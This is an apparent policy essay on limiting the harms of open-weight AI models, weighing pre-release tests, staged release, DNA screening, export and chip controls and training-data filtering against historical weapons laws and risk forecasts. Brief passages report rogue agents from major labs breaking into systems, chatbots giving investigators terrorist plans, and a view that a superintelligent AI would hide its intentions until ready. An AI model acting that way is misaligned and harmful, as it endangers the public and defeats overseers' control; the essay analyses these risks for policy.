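| Arms export rules | Export controls on weights and chips | Published weights cross every border at once |
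| Buybacks | None | A seller can keep a perfect copy |
| Policing attackers | The same | A model on a private machine leaves fewer traces |
| No close precedent | Leaving dangerous material out of training data | Attackers can put some of it back |

### Testing before release

The explosives laws of the 1870s and 1880s required manufacturers to get permission before making any explosives. The equivalent for a model is a test it must pass before publication.

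The same test would be harder for open-weight models to pass, because users can remove their filters. A closed model that is good at cyberattacks could pass if its developer added filters, but an open-weight model could pass a serious test only if it lacked the dangerous ability. Its developer may have to remove that ability, as Moonshot tried to do with some of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills.

Developers mostly decide for themselves what to test. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for extra safety tests. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. OpenAI's caution therefore did little to limit what an attacker could download.

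The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI advises developers of both open and closed models to take safety measures before release. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the code is voluntary and focuses on the period before release because open-weight models are hard to monitor afterward.

Some developers also attach conditions to the use of their weights. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but *Beyond the Binary* mentions allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models anyway. An inspector could close a dynamite factory that broke the terms of its licence, but Meta had no practical way to make the Chinese military delete its copies of the weights.

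### Staged release

A developer can publish a model in steps and stop if something goes wrong. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that it feared people would use to mass-produce misleading text. It published four versions of increasing size over nine months and found no strong evidence of misuse. But two graduate students published their own copy of the largest version more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

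Developers could also give the weights only to approved people. Meta tried this in February 2023, when it shared its first LLaMA model with researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan.

Leaks are a problem for the tiered system that Özcan and colleagues propose. More capable models would have to meet stricter conditions before release, and in high-stakes fields only verified users might get the weights. Each of those users would hold a complete copy, so one careless or dishonest user could make the weights public. Verified users could instead run the model on somebody else's secure machines, but then the model would no longer really be open-weight.

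A developer can also announce a model and wait before publishing the weights. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). Eleven days may be enough to notice strange behaviour, but that gives defenders little time to prepare. WannaCry spread through organisations that still hadn't installed a free patch 59 days after its release.

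### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories can order custom-made DNA from specialist companies. To screen an order, the company compares it with a list of dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. This screening is the closest match to the controls on bomb ingredients.

Screening orders should be easier than controlling fertiliser. There are far fewer suppliers, and most of their customers are laboratories, so checks would inconvenience few members of the public. Many of the largest suppliers have screened orders voluntarily since 2009. In 2024 the Biden administration told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but the rules did not cover buyers without federal money. President Trump ordered a revision of the rules in May 2025.

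Suppliers' existing checks on orders have been easy to get past. In 2023 researchers at MIT, with the FBI's approval, sent disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus to 38 suppliers, and 36 filled them. Screening orders also can't stop someone who already has access to a pathogen, as the FBI believes the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters did.

A 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, tries to put numbers on the risk. Its author guesses that publishing models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average. Most of these would come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the post says killed about 30 million people. If all of them did, the added chance would be:

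100,000 ÷ 30,000,000 ≈ 0.33 percent a year

The post puts it at "somewhat more than 0.1%", so its figures agree only roughly. The author thinks much better DNA screening could remove most of this early risk, though not the later risk from models that can help design new pathogens. These are one person's guesses, but they explain why people who disagree about open weights often agree about screening. Screening would help against attackers whatever model they used, and it doesn't require anyone to stop publishing.

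Badly designed controls can also hinder defence. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argue in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that American rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the danger.

### Export controls on weights

Export controls on a leading AI model have been tried only once. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. NCUSCR, an American organisation that works on relations with China, describes this as the first time the government had controlled a frontier model itself rather than the chips it runs on.

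The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the controls were hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. They still showed that a government can cut off a closed model within days, whereas ordering Moonshot to withdraw K3 would not have affected copies that had already been downloaded.

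American export rules generally don't cover public information. The Biden administration's plan to control model weights applied only to closed models, as Just Security points out, and the Trump administration dropped the plan in May 2025. Under rules like these, a developer could avoid the licence requirement by publishing its weights, even though a control on dangerous models should discourage publication.

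Congress or the Commerce Department could change this. In 2020 the department extended its controls to files for printing guns, even when people post them online. A similar rule for weights would probably end up in court, as the gun files did. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but thinks any licensing system should include free-speech protections.

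Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A government could still act on the developer's own servers before publication, the chips developers need for training, and the companies that rent out computing power.

### Limits on chips

Governments can control the supply of advanced AI chips because only a few companies can make them and shipments can be inspected. But a small group can run a leading open-weight model on eight chips, which it can buy or rent by the hour, so chip controls do little to stop attackers from using models that already exist. The controls mainly slow down developers in other countries, which could lengthen the capability lag.

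It is hard to tell how well this works. Chinese companies have kept releasing more capable open-weight models despite the American restrictions, according to another article on Just Security. The newsletter article *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* reports that Z.ai trained one of them, GLM-5, entirely on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. The controls haven't stopped Chinese developers, but limiting their supply of chips may have kept them from catching up completely.

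Developers can also make up for a shortage of chips through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The stronger model's owner can look for accounts that send suspiciously large numbers of requests, much as a chemical supplier looks for odd orders. But it is harder to tell distillation from heavy ordinary use than to spot a student ordering an explosive ingredient.

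### Removing dangerous material from training data

A developer can try to keep a model from learning something dangerous by filtering its training text. The nearest historical parallel would be a chemistry course that left out explosives, but no government relied on anything like that.

Filtering training data works better than most other safeguards for open-weight models because it leaves less for an attacker to restore. In *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 experiment, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed material related to biological threats from the training data of fairly small models. Further training on up to 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of that kind of text did not restore the missing knowledge. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied with a question, for example through a search tool.

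Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, compare this with other attempts:

| What developers tried to remove | Result |
|---|---|
| A whole area of science or engineering | Fairly durable |
| Dangerous biology, in gpt-oss | Ineffective |
| A narrow scientific topic | Not durable |
| A tendency, such as toxic language | Not durable |
| Hacking skills | Unresolved, because defenders need them too |

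The gpt-oss result came from OpenAI's own researchers, so success seems to depend on how a developer filters the data. Developers rarely publish how much they removed, which makes it hard to tell why one attempt worked and another didn't. The filter in O'Brien's experiment used less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training, but it removed many harmless documents. A larger model might also infer some of the removed material from the rest of its training data.

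According to a guess in the LessWrong post, filtering and similar methods could cut the risk from biological weapons to between a half and a third. That reduction would be well worth the low cost, although a determined group with some expertise could still find and use the missing papers.

### Police work and buybacks

Police could use almost the same methods against attackers who use open-weight models. Italian officers stopped anarchist plots by using informers and their own knowledge of emigrant communities, which worked regardless of where the attackers had learned to make bombs. Someone who uses an open-weight model may still talk to accomplices, buy materials and visit the target. In the case of the Lubbock student, the FBI needed only a chemical supplier's report.

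But a model can do work that once required an accomplice, and the police often learned about crimes from accomplices. They have the most trouble with cybercriminals, who may live in a country that won't extradite them. These criminals may be arrested years after the damage, or never.

Gun buybacks have no equivalent for model weights because the seller of a file can keep a copy. A website can remove a harmful model, as Hugging Face has done, but that only makes the model harder for casual users to find.

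### Using the lag to prepare

If these controls can only delay the spread of dangerous abilities, the delay is useful mainly for preparing defences. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued this in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*. When an ability first appears, only a few companies can afford to build a model that has it, but the cost then falls until many people can. Stopping them for good would require increasingly intrusive control over computers and software, so Toner would rather use the time before the ability spreads, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare for it.

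The argument depends on how long the preparations take. Defenders who start when a closed model first shows an ability will be ready only if:

time to notice the danger + time to develop a defence + time to put it in place < capability lag

For cyberattacks, the lag is about four to seven months. A programmer can often fix a flaw in days, so defenders have a reasonable chance if people install the fixes quickly.

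Biological defences take much longer to develop. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine almost 11 months later. That was far faster than usual, and most of the world waited longer for doses. If open-weight models are only a few months behind in biology, a vaccine programme that begins with the first warning will finish too late.

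Governments already expect models to get better at biology, so they could improve DNA screening and disease surveillance and stockpile protective equipment now, without waiting for that warning. Özcan and colleagues suggest that specialist agencies work with the institutes that test AI models. The international body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, for example, already has scientific advisers who study new technologies. The agencies could tell testers which abilities matter, and would get earlier notice when a model acquired one.

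### Software security in 2026

The year's software flaws are the best test of the preparation argument so far, and the results were mixed.

On 21 October the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported that month in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* that researchers had found the flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws got out before the fixes were ready, and organizations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK had found no reports of mass attacks.

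The defenders did well in this case. They had the better models and found the flaws first, and everyone could see the problem was urgent. The outcome is weaker evidence of how defenders would do with obscure software that a single volunteer maintains.

Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its AI is more worrying. In November Infosecurity Magazine reported that the security company VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. On that count, the maintainers had fixed about 4 percent. Some fixes may be missing from the ledger, but the backlog is too large for that to fully explain it. AI has made finding flaws much faster, but people still have to check each report, write a fix that doesn't break anything and persuade users to install it.

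Attackers will probably never exploit most of these flaws. Across all software, they exploit only about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws, according to VulnCheck figures that the French site Clubic reported in November. At that rate, they would use about 70 of the 4,866. The rate could rise now that an open-weight model can produce a working attack for about $1,000. A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so the days between a fix's release and its installation may become the most dangerous.

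More money for maintainers and automatic updates would probably help as much as more months of warning, because defenders already know about thousands of flaws they haven't repaired.

### Who wants which limits?

The signatories of the July 2026 letter oppose early restrictions on open weights. Nvidia and Microsoft led the group, according to Fortune (2026), and more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. The signatories argue in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) that open weights let small companies, universities and hospitals use advanced AI without paying a leading developer for every task. They also argue that customers can keep their data and adapt a model to their needs without depending on one supplier, and that competition lowers prices.

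On safety, the signatories accept that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see, while many independent researchers can examine an open one, and that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. They ask the government to pay for shared data and testing tools and to give start-ups and researchers more computing power.

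Many of the signatories would profit from this policy. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers. That doesn't make the arguments wrong, and Hugging Face did need an open-weight model to investigate the attack on its systems after closed models refused to help.

Anthropic did not sign. Three days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a company statement that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous abilities were "a public good". He thought banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition without stopping criminals. He called instead for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

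Amodei doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that a model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years. The signatories' main example is cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws, so each side may be right about its own example.

Critics think Anthropic's position comes close to the ban the company says it doesn't support. The blogger Xe Iaso makes this charge in *Anthropic posted cringe on main* (2026), and Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, calls the statement ambiguous because the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. The critics have a point, because if a mandatory test covered hacking and a failure blocked publication, the best open-weight models might soon be illegal to release, while closed models with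 the same skills could stay on sale behind filters. Amodei answers that tests should determine how dangerous the models are, and that less capable ones would be exempt.

Anthropic would also gain from such a rule. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, warn of "regulatory capture", meaning safety rules that protect the largest companies from competitors. OpenAI had urged caution about open models that week but also signed the letter.

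Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes restrictions, argues for a mix of open and closed models and says that the companies that provide access to them are often best placed to act against misuse. This role resembles the duty of dynamite dealers to know their customers, but it would reach only attackers who rent a model, not those who run one on their own hardware. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting access to a model controls an ability at all, or only who can use it easily. The history of weapons suggests that making an ability harder to use can help a good deal, since many attackers give up or choose something weaker.

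Alexander says that he and most AI safety organisations have stayed neutral on open weights. He thinks open weights probably can't last, but he would rather wait for events to show this than fight a popular cause. The LessWrong author also advises safety campaigners not to oppose these releases yet, despite the estimate of 100,000 deaths a year, because open weights help outside researchers study how to keep AI under human control.

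### American and Chinese policy

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the government test certain models up to 30 days before release if the developer agrees. On 4 August officials told companies that the plan covered closed American models with the most advanced hacking skills and exempted open-weight ones, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) and Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (2026). On safety grounds this is backwards, because testing before release matters most for models that developers can't withdraw.

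Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to include powerful open-weight models after all. The government finalised the plan in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders can't check what it covers. Open-weight AI was missing from a White House list of 15 critical technologies that month (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). Some officials have reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese models, while others want the United States to lead in open-weight AI.

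China reviews AI before release more strictly than the United States does. Companies must pass a security assessment and register each public AI service with the internet regulator, and more than 700 models had gone through this process by the end of 2025, according to the American security and law website Lawfare. But *Beyond the Binary* finds that the rules focus on matters such as political content and users' rights. The rules also apply to services, so they do little about a person abroad who downloads the weights.

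China's government has not decided how open the country's models should be. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for "open source and openness", and also for secure and controllable AI. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against quoting only the call for openness. Chinese companies also publish weights for business reasons that may not last. A product director at Z.ai told an interviewer that the company had to be open "right now" so that people would use its models.

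If only the United States limited the release of model weights, attackers could still use Chinese models, which make up most of the strongest open-weight models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) therefore argues that the United States should develop safer open-weight models of its own. Ordinary users might switch to these, but attackers would choose the less safe models. The St Petersburg Protocol of 1904 had a similar weakness, because anarchists could live in countries that had refused to sign it.

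Amodei accepts that mandatory tests would have to be global and that China would need to agree. He thinks China might, at least on biological weapons, because a pandemic would threaten it too. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Trump gave no details, and neither government has announced a limit on publishing weights.

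## How well can the historical cases forecast the harm?

A government deciding whether to limit the publication of weights needs some idea of how many deaths are at stake. The usual method, which Kempkey and colleagues apply to terrorism, is to multiply three numbers:

expected deaths a year = attempts a year × chance of success × deaths per success

"Expected" means the average over many imagined repeats of the same year. The identity in the first section used deaths per attempt. This model splits that number into the chance that an attempt succeeds and the deaths per successful attack, because a new tool might make attacks succeed more often without making each success deadlier.

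### An invented example

Suppose small groups attempt ten attacks a year with some weapon, one in five succeeds, and each success kills five people. All the numbers here are made up.

10 × 0.2 × 5 = 10 deaths a year

A new tool then doubles both the number of attempts and the chance of success:

20 × 0.4 × 5 = 40 deaths a year

If deaths quadrupled because successful attacks rose from two a year to eight, people would soon notice. At the old rate, a year with eight or more successful attacks would occur by chance only about once in 900 years.

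Now go back to ten attempts a year and suppose that one attempt in 1,000 kills 100,000 people. This adds:

10 × 0.001 × 100,000 = 1,000 deaths a year

The rare disaster accounts for 100 times as many expected deaths as the ordinary attacks. But the chance that 35 years, or 350 attempts, would pass without one is:

0.999³⁵⁰ ≈ 70%

A historian with 35 years of records would therefore usually find no disaster and put the average at about 10 deaths a year, when it is really 1,010. If the records did include a disaster, the historian's average would be at least 2,867, nearly three times too high. A longer record would not help much. To be 95 percent sure that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 ends in disaster, the historian would need about 3,000 attempts without one, which would take 300 years.

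We can therefore learn far more from history about ordinary attacks than about extreme ones. Dynamite bombings, rifle killings and cartel drone attacks happened often enough to give useful statistics, but the 33 biological attacks recorded in 50 years are too few. The selection problem is also worse for deadlier weapons.

### How AI could change the three numbers

Kempkey and colleagues think help with planning is likely to increase both the number of attempts and their chance of success. They see more deaths per success as only a "realistic possibility", or slightly less than even odds on the British intelligence scale they use, because physically carrying out an attack would still be hard. Skills that fighters bring home from wars should affect the chance of success more than the number of attempts. These judgements cover the direction of each change but not its size, so nobody can put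 them into the formula. They also apply only if small groups get hold of capable models.

With most weapons, the number of attackers limits the number of attempts. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which uses a similar multiplication, points out that this may stop being true because one person running automated attacks could make vastly more attempts than one person could before. The number of attempts could then depend on what the AI can do and hardly at all on how many people want to attack. Among the historical cases, only attack software such as WannaCry worked like this.

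The same work estimates that an open-weight model with the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview would cause between $27.2 billion and $271.6 billion in extra harm. The tenfold range comes entirely from different assumptions about how much harm attackers would do without AI, so even a perfect measurement of the model's abilities would not narrow it.

### Estimating a disaster that has never happened

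Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to estimate the chance that a lone attacker or very small group would start an epidemic with an engineered virus. The model has six factors:

- the number of people with a given level of scientific training
- the share of them who could make a virus
- the share whom somebody would catch or stop
- the share who would try in a given year
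- the chance that the virus would spread widely
- the number of deaths if it did

Nobody has carried out such an attack, so Righetti drew the figures from failed and smaller attacks, comparisons with other kinds of event, and expert judgement.

Righetti puts the present chance at 0.15 percent a year. It would rise to about 1 percent if AI let an extra 10 percent of science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan the attack. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, though the 90 percent range for the higher figure runs from 1,200 to 305,000. Six experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the model gave similar figures, with expected deaths rising from 2,000 to 8,000.

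The higher estimate is 1 percent a year, the same as the chance given to the invented disaster. At that rate, 35 years without a man-made epidemic of this kind would be about 70 percent likely, compared with about 95 percent at 0.15 percent a year. The absence of such an epidemic over that period is therefore almost no help in choosing between the two estimates, even though they differ nearly sevenfold.

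In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) use the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of judging future risks only by past experience. To correct for this, they propose that one team write detailed stories of possible disasters and a separate team of insurance analysts estimate the likelihood and cost of each. They borrow the idea from a US government programme that makes insurers estimate their losses from imaginary terrorist attacks, such as a car bomb spreading radioactive material over Atlanta. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) argues that the government should do the same for the worst AI risks.

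This would probably improve estimates of the damage, but it is less clear whether it would improve estimates of the likelihood of an attack. The insurers in the Atlanta exercise could assume that the bomb had gone off and look up which buildings they covered. They have no comparable records for estimating how often somebody will try.

### Would small attacks give a warning?

Governments may not need to forecast the disaster if smaller attacks come first. Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026 that they probably will. He thinks the public hates paying to prepare for a threat but is eager to react once it has struck, as it was after the September 11 attacks and COVID-19. He concludes that campaigners should save their influence for dangers where it would be too late to react after the first attack. He includes a takeover by superintelligent AI among these, because such an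 AI would hide its intentions until it was ready.

He does not put open-weight models there. If criminals did billions of dollars of damage with them, governments would ban them long before the internet became unusable. AI would also make biological attackers twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective. Someone who would have killed one person by mailing anthrax would kill two, and that alone would make the government panic.

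Alexander himself raises the best counterargument, which is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. He thinks it more likely that AI will also make attacks more frequent, and that hacking will get people's attention anyway.

The counterargument seems stronger than he allows. In the list of 42 biological incidents from 1972 to 2014, only the anthrax letters killed anyone. Suppose that AI doubled the rate of fatal attacks to two every 43 years, and that attackers took four years to go from twice to a thousand times as effective. The four years are a guess. The chance of no fatal attack in that time would be:

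e^(−2 × 4 ÷ 43) ≈ 83%

A doubling of deaths per attack is also hard to detect when most attacks kill nobody, because the toll of those attacks would stay at zero. If the attacker ran an open-weight model at home, investigators might never learn that AI had helped.

So the argument depends mainly on hacking. A hacking crisis would reduce the biological danger only if governments responded by restricting the models themselves. They imposed no comparable restrictions after WannaCry or Mirai.

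### Did early attacks bring prompt and effective laws?

Governments have sometimes reacted to attacks very quickly and sometimes taken decades.

| Attack | Law or agreement | Delay | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Fenian dynamite bombs, January 1881 | British explosives law, April 1883 | 27 months | Bombings for 21 more months |
| Haymarket bomb in Chicago, May 1886 | First comparable US federal explosives law, October 1917 | 31 years | It applied only in war or emergency |
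| Bomb in the French parliament, December 1893 | Laws on explosives and anarchist groups and propaganda | 9 days | A café bombing within two months |
| Chicago garage murders, February 1929 | US tax and register for machine guns, June 1934 | 5 years | Machine guns stayed rare in crime |
| Port Arthur shootings, April 1996 | Australian ban on most semi-automatic rifles | 12 days | No shooting with five or more victims killed until 2018 |

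Alexander is right that governments react, but for dynamite the reaction was rarely both prompt and effective. France acted fastest, but six months later an anarchist killed its president with a knife. The American machine-gun law has the best record of the early laws, but it took five years, and few people had bought the guns by then. Australia's response was quick, but it came decades after semi-automatic rifles went on sale.

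Some attacks did not lead to lasting laws. The Wall Street bomb of 1920 killed more people than any of the dynamite attacks in the table, yet Congress did not pass permanent controls on explosives for another 50 years.

These delays were bearable because dynamite hardly changed while Parliament decided what to do. If the length of the tasks that closed models can complete kept doubling every 5.5 months, it would grow about thirtyfold in the 27 months Britain took, and open-weight models would be only months behind.

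Aum Shinrikyo is the strongest precedent against Alexander's argument. The cult's sarin attack in Matsumoto in June 1994 was the kind of warning he describes, a fairly small attack with a new weapon, but the police at first suspected a local man whose own wife had been badly poisoned. Japan did not ban the making of sarin until April 1995, a month after the cult attacked the Tokyo subway.

September 11 also doesn't fit his argument well. Al-Qaeda had killed more than 200 people at two American embassies in 1998, and the CIA repeatedly warned in the spring and summer of 2001 that the group was planning a large attack. According to an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, senior Bush administration officials were nevertheless taken completely by surprise because they were preoccupied with hostile states such as Iraq. The anthrax letters later that year fit his argument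 better, because within a year Congress had tightened the rules for laboratories that held dangerous germs.

Governments have already had some warnings about AI. *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) reports that rogue agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into hundreds of company and government systems this year. On 18 November the US Government Accountability Office said that four leading chatbots had given its investigators workable plans for terrorist attacks, according to *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026). OpenAI paused some of its training, but no government has limited the publication of weights. These incidents involved closed models, so they don't directly test Alexander's prediction.

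A larger attack could well bring the panic Alexander expects. Breaking Defense (2026) argues that it could lead to heavy-handed rules, including limits on distributing models. Such rules would stop only later releases. That is tolerable if the model used in the attack is only slightly dangerous, as Alexander assumes, but much less so if the model is more dangerous than that.

### Forecasts that can be scored

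Forecasts about terrorism are often too vague to check. Righetti mentions a 2005 survey in which experts gave a 50 percent chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. Insurgents in Iraq used chlorine in a series of truck bombs in 2006 and 2007. The attacks literally fit the forecast, but the explosions caused most of the deaths, and this was hardly the catastrophe people feared.

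*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* does better on this point because events could prove its nine predictions wrong. Casper and colleagues published them in October 2026, before any major attack of the kind they describe. The predictions are about how such an attack would happen, so nobody can test them until one occurs, and a long period without an attack would not count against them.

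In his interview with Pazzanese, Casper defined a major event as terrorism that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. He expects a very large one to involve either an open-weight model or a poorly protected closed one. This prediction would be hard to prove wrong, because it excludes only well-protected closed models, and people would probably call a closed model poorly protected once a terrorist had used it. Giving odds for each kind of model would be much more informative.

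In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions and checks them later, surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median answers. The 2031 and 2035 figures below for a harmful event are approximate because they come from multiplying two of those medians.

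| Event | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2031 | About 16% | About 18% |
| The same, by 2035 | About 31% | About 35% |
| The same, by the end of 2050 | 62% | 70% |
| US, UK or EU restricts a model's first release on safety grounds, by 2030 | 50% | 50% |

The public gave the harmful event a 35 percent chance by 2050. The forecasters thought such an event would most likely come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and they ranked the deliberate use of AI as a weapon lower, so none of these figures is a forecast of terrorism. The institute's damage threshold is also 100 times Casper's. An attack like NotPetya, which did about $10 billion of damage, would pass Casper's threshold if terrorists carried it out with AI, but would fall far short of the institute's.

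Respondents to the survey also estimated the chance that, by 2050, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population. Experts put it at 1 percent if AI progress is slow and 5 percent if it is rapid. Some forecasters gave low figures because, like Alexander, they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe that large could happen.

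The forecasts for cybercrime will be the easiest to check, because the FBI publishes total reported losses every year. These were $10.3 billion in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2031, the median expert expects $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. But if losses kept doubling every three years, they would reach about $85 billion by then. A total of $70 billion would therefore not show that AI had sped up the growth of cybercrime.

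Forecasters have a mixed record on AI and biology. Before the 2025 laboratory trial with novices, the median forecaster expected 27 percent of those with AI to succeed at three core tasks, but 5 percent did, according to the institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Superforecasters came closer than the biosecurity and virology experts.

Forecasters overestimated how much AI would help a beginner at the bench, but they underestimated how well it would do on written problems. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a man-made epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI gained abilities such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most thought AI would not match such a team on that test until after 2030, but a model had already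 done so by the time the study came out in 2025. Anyone using their estimates of biological risk should allow for errors in both directions.

### What would count against the historical analogy?

If open-weight models follow the pattern of earlier technologies, computer crime should rise first, with people who were already criminals responsible for most of the increase. Biological and chemical attacks should stay rare and usually fail, because materials and practical skill are still scarce. The FBI's figures on computer crime losses offer a rough test of the first prediction. If the recent trend continues, losses would be about $42 billion in 2028. A much higher total would support the analogy if investigators traced a good share of the increase to open-weight models.

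The historical cases would prove too pessimistic if cybercrime losses levelled off while anyone could download a model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3. Criminals were using EternalBlue and Mirai within weeks of their release, so several years without a comparable surge in attacks would suggest that AI helps defenders more than those tools did.

A forecast based on the historical cases would be badly wrong if someone with no laboratory training and no organisation used an open-weight model to kill dozens of people with a biological weapon. One such attack would be enough to show that a lack of training and organisation no longer prevents them. Repeating the laboratory trial with a current open-weight model could reveal the problem sooner. If novices with the model completed the whole process several times as often as those with only the internet, the failures of groups like Aum would no longer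 be much reason to expect others to fail. A surge in attempted attacks without a matching rise in the number of attackers would also be a bad sign.
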